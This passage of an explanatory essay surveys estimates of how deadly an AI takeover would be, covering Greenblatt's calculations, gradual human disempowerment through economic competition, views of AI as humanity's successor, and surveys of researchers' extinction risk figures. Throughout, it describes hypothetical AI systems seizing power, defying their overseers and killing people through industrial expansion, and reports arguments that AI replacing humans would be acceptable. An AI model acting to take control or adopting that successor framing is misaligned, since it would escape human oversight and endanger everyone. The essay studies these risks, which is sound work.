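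Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them so drastically against their will that they become someone else, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it. He doesn't count people who freely choose to have their minds run as software. He uses "extinction" to mean that a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably because of the AIs' industrial growth. But he thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare people, either because they cared or because someone else, such as aliens, would reward them for it. He also sees a 20 per cent chance that this would not be enough, for example because AIs were racing one another. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent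 chance that the motive exists and is enough. He raises this a little because some AIs might care about people a great deal, and others might not want to grow quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
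| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5%, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |
| A wish to kill people or alter them | 4% | A further 4% chance that many people die |

If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 22 per cent, which is close to Greenblatt's rounded figure of 25 per cent. He guesses that about 35 per cent of people would die in a takeover that doesn't end in extinction. Using his rounded figure, the average share of people killed across all takeovers is 25 + 0.75 × 35, or about 51 per cent.

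If an AI cared slightly about people, that concern would protect them better from its industrial expansion than from its takeover. The AI would delay its factories a little for our sake, but it wouldn't accept a noticeably lower chance of taking control.

### Why the estimates differ

Greenblatt's calculation depends most on the 85 per cent. A commenter accepted the outline of his argument but gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little about keeping people alive. Taking 12 per cent from that range and multiplying it by 0.8 gives about 10 per cent, so industry would kill a large share of people after roughly nine takeovers in ten. Yudkowsky and Soares also think even slight concern is unlikely, which is the main reason they expect everyone to die and Greenblatt doesn't.

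The commenter put the chance that training would leave an AI with the right kind of concern at only 1 per cent, arguing that if developers had managed to make a superintelligence care about actual humans, it probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a good argument against expecting an AI to care strongly about humans after a takeover. It is less convincing as an argument that an AI wouldn't devote even a trillionth of its resources to them, since training could fail badly enough to cause a takeover and still leave the AI with that much concern.

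Christiano's 2023 estimates are close to Greenblatt's. He gave a 22 per cent chance of a takeover and an 11 per cent chance of one that killed most people, which implies that about half of takeovers would do so. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He has become more worried since 2023 about losing control soon and, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, although most people could survive such a loss.

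John Clark Levin likes some of Greenblatt's approach but expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He doubts that people would stand by while an AI's factories boiled the oceans. He thinks they would fight, and would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids can also limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill about half the passengers. He also questions whether a rogue AI would calmly work out what fraction of the galaxies it would lose by sparing us, since current models that defy people often seem to be hallucinating or playing a malicious character.

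Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that AI leaves nobody alive, or only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures in which AI does not take over. If it does, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

We can reproduce the 89 per cent by assuming every takeover kills at least 1 per cent of people and the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. But if 13 points of the 63 were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 50, or 66 per cent. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore disagree partly about how often an AI could win without much killing.

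Greenblatt doesn't think these disagreements should change much of what people do, because a takeover is worth preventing whether it would kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths. That seems right before a takeover, but once one had begun, people would have to decide whether to resist, and the likelihood that the AI would spare them if they gave in would matter a great deal.

### Losing power without a takeover

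People could also lose power without any AI seizing it. Greenblatt's estimate leaves this out, because he doesn't count power that AIs buy or trade for, provided they mostly keep their side of the deals. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that competition could permanently disempower humanity even if AI improved only gradually and no AIs worked together to gain power.

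One reason economies and governments serve people is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most customers have money because someone pays them to work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. We have never seen an economy that didn't need human workers, so it is easy to overlook how much that need protects us.

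If AIs could do the work better and more cheaply, the protection would weaken. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that gave its AIs more freedom. As wages shrank, people would have less influence over what companies produced. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Even past regimes that treated their people appallingly depended on them, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society run by AIs might survive without meeting those needs.

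In the milder version of their argument, which they call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that people own 100 units of wealth growing by 3 per cent a year, and AIs control 1 unit growing by 30 per cent a year. After thirty years, people have about 243 units and AIs have about 2,600. People are more than twice as rich but own less than a tenth of the total. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AIs outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

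People in this story are competitors, much like the horses that cars replaced. The story also gives reason to doubt Moravec's forecast, in which people keep the vote and so automated companies pay for humanity's long retirement. Voting gives people less power when the companies can use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

One might expect people to notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures would reinforce one another. People might try to protect their jobs through the state, for example, while companies were spending their growing profits on getting the state to let them replace workers. This makes failure plausible, but people would start with all the votes and nearly all the property. Pensioners already keep a good deal of political influence without working. (They do, however, live among workers who hope to draw a pension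 one day, and AIs would have no such reason to support us.)

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption that AI would keep improving without interruption while people lost influence. AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, which need a society that works reasonably well. If gradual disempowerment led to political or economic collapse, the collapse might halt the AI progress that was causing the disempowerment. This could harm the people living through it, but it could also prevent the loss of control from becoming permanent.

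Kulveit and colleagues believe nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. Making each AI do what its developers intended would not be enough, because obedient AIs could still replace workers, and governments and companies would then have less reason to pay attention to people whose labour they no longer needed.

### Whether being left alone would be good

In the most attractive version of the departure view, AIs leave us Earth, its climate and its sunlight, and take everything else. Many writers would still call this an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost most of its potential. Our galaxy alone has at least 100 billion stars. If the value of the future is roughly proportional to the number of good lives in it, people confined to one planet would have lost nearly all of it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly consider relative disempowerment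 an enormous loss, even if nobody lives worse than today.

Someone who cares chiefly about people now alive could reasonably disagree. Most people aren't planning for humanity to settle other galaxies, and they might be delighted if their children were safe and the machines had gone. This may help explain why the superforecasters were much less sure than Carlsmith that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

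Being left alone could disappoint even those who care only about people alive today. AIs that wanted no rivals might forbid us to build advanced AI, so we would lose whatever help it could have given with cancer or ageing. We would also have to rely on the AIs continuing to leave us alone. Still, anyone who had expected the AIs to kill them would find this a very good outcome.

### AI as humanity's successor

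Other people deny that losing the future to AI would be a tragedy, because they see AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad even if AIs took over and killed us all. Humans succeeded earlier forms of life, and he finds it "kind of arrogant" to think our form should be the last. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page reportedly called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

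Yudkowsky and Soares reply to Sutton and Page in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online companion to their book. They share some of the two men's sympathies. They care about minds that run on transistors, would hate to see civilization locked into this century's values, and think humanity should build superintelligence someday. But they expect that a superintelligence built in a rush would create almost nothing of value, even by very broad standards. It might not be conscious. Even if it were, it might not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds, and it could prevent others from doing so, including young alien civilizations whose stars it reached first.

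Soares illustrates this with a parable. An AI burns everyone on Earth for fuel, then builds galaxy after galaxy of puppet shows that satisfy the drives it picked up in training. The shows are very complex because the puppets never say the same thing twice, but no conscious being watches them. The AI never had feelings, and it long ago had itself taken apart to allow more shows.

This is a strong reply to Page, because the intelligence that is best at winning resources need not be best in any other way. The reply is weaker against someone who hopes for a particular kind of successor, since an AI that learned from human writing might be conscious and might carry on some of what people value. But people can't yet tell which kind of AI they would get, and someone can welcome a successor without accepting the death of eight billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans could wait,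 learn more, and eventually live alongside new minds.

How much we would lose if AIs left also depends on what kind of successors they were. If they filled the galaxy with happy and curious minds, someone who valued all minds equally might think very little had been lost, even though humans had only one planet. But nearly everything beyond Earth would go to waste if they filled it with mindless imitations.

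### What researchers and forecasters expect

Surveys group these outcomes in different ways. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers several questions about them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the researchers' answers to one of those questions with answers from an audience at Harvard. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to have disagreeing experts and forecasters work through their differences. The newest forecasts here come from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

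| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same outcome | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 22 experts and forecasters | An existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among the sceptics |
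| Expert panel, 2026 | By 2100, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The researchers had to decide for themselves which kinds of disempowerment were as severe as extinction. Permanent confinement probably would be, but a comfortable life on an Earth that AIs had left to us might not. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the dispute). AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to doubts about the wording by noting that researchers gave similar answers to four versions of the question, with a median of 10 per cent for one and 5 per cent for the rest. But every version was about extinction or something like it, so comparing them can't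 settle Dietterich's objection.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most. An open question like this can show what researchers think of without prompting, but not how likely they think each risk is. Someone whose main worry is misinformation might still give extinction a 5 per cent chance.

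The answer depends heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience's average was three times that of the researchers, and people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a typical answer of about 10 per cent from 241 AI models built by 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, which includes a lot of argument about AI risk, so we shouldn't treat their answers as 241 independent estimates.

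The 2026 panel was asked about mass death, whether or not it involved an AI takeover, so a takeover in which few people die would not count. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some panel members expected such events to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

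In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics', and long discussion barely changed either side's view. A person can favour caution without sharing the concerned group's estimate, because even a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be a good reason to want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to do so.

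Some people inside the companies give higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Common Dreams reported that he meant within the next decade and considered the risk from present models low. Alex Turner had become sceptical of using his own theorems to predict that AIs would seek power. He left Google DeepMind in June and agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

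Hubinger's figure combines the chance of a takeover with the chance that it would end in extinction. A 10 per cent chance of extinction by takeover would require at least a 40 per cent chance of a takeover if only a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, but little more than 10 per cent if nearly all of them did, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.
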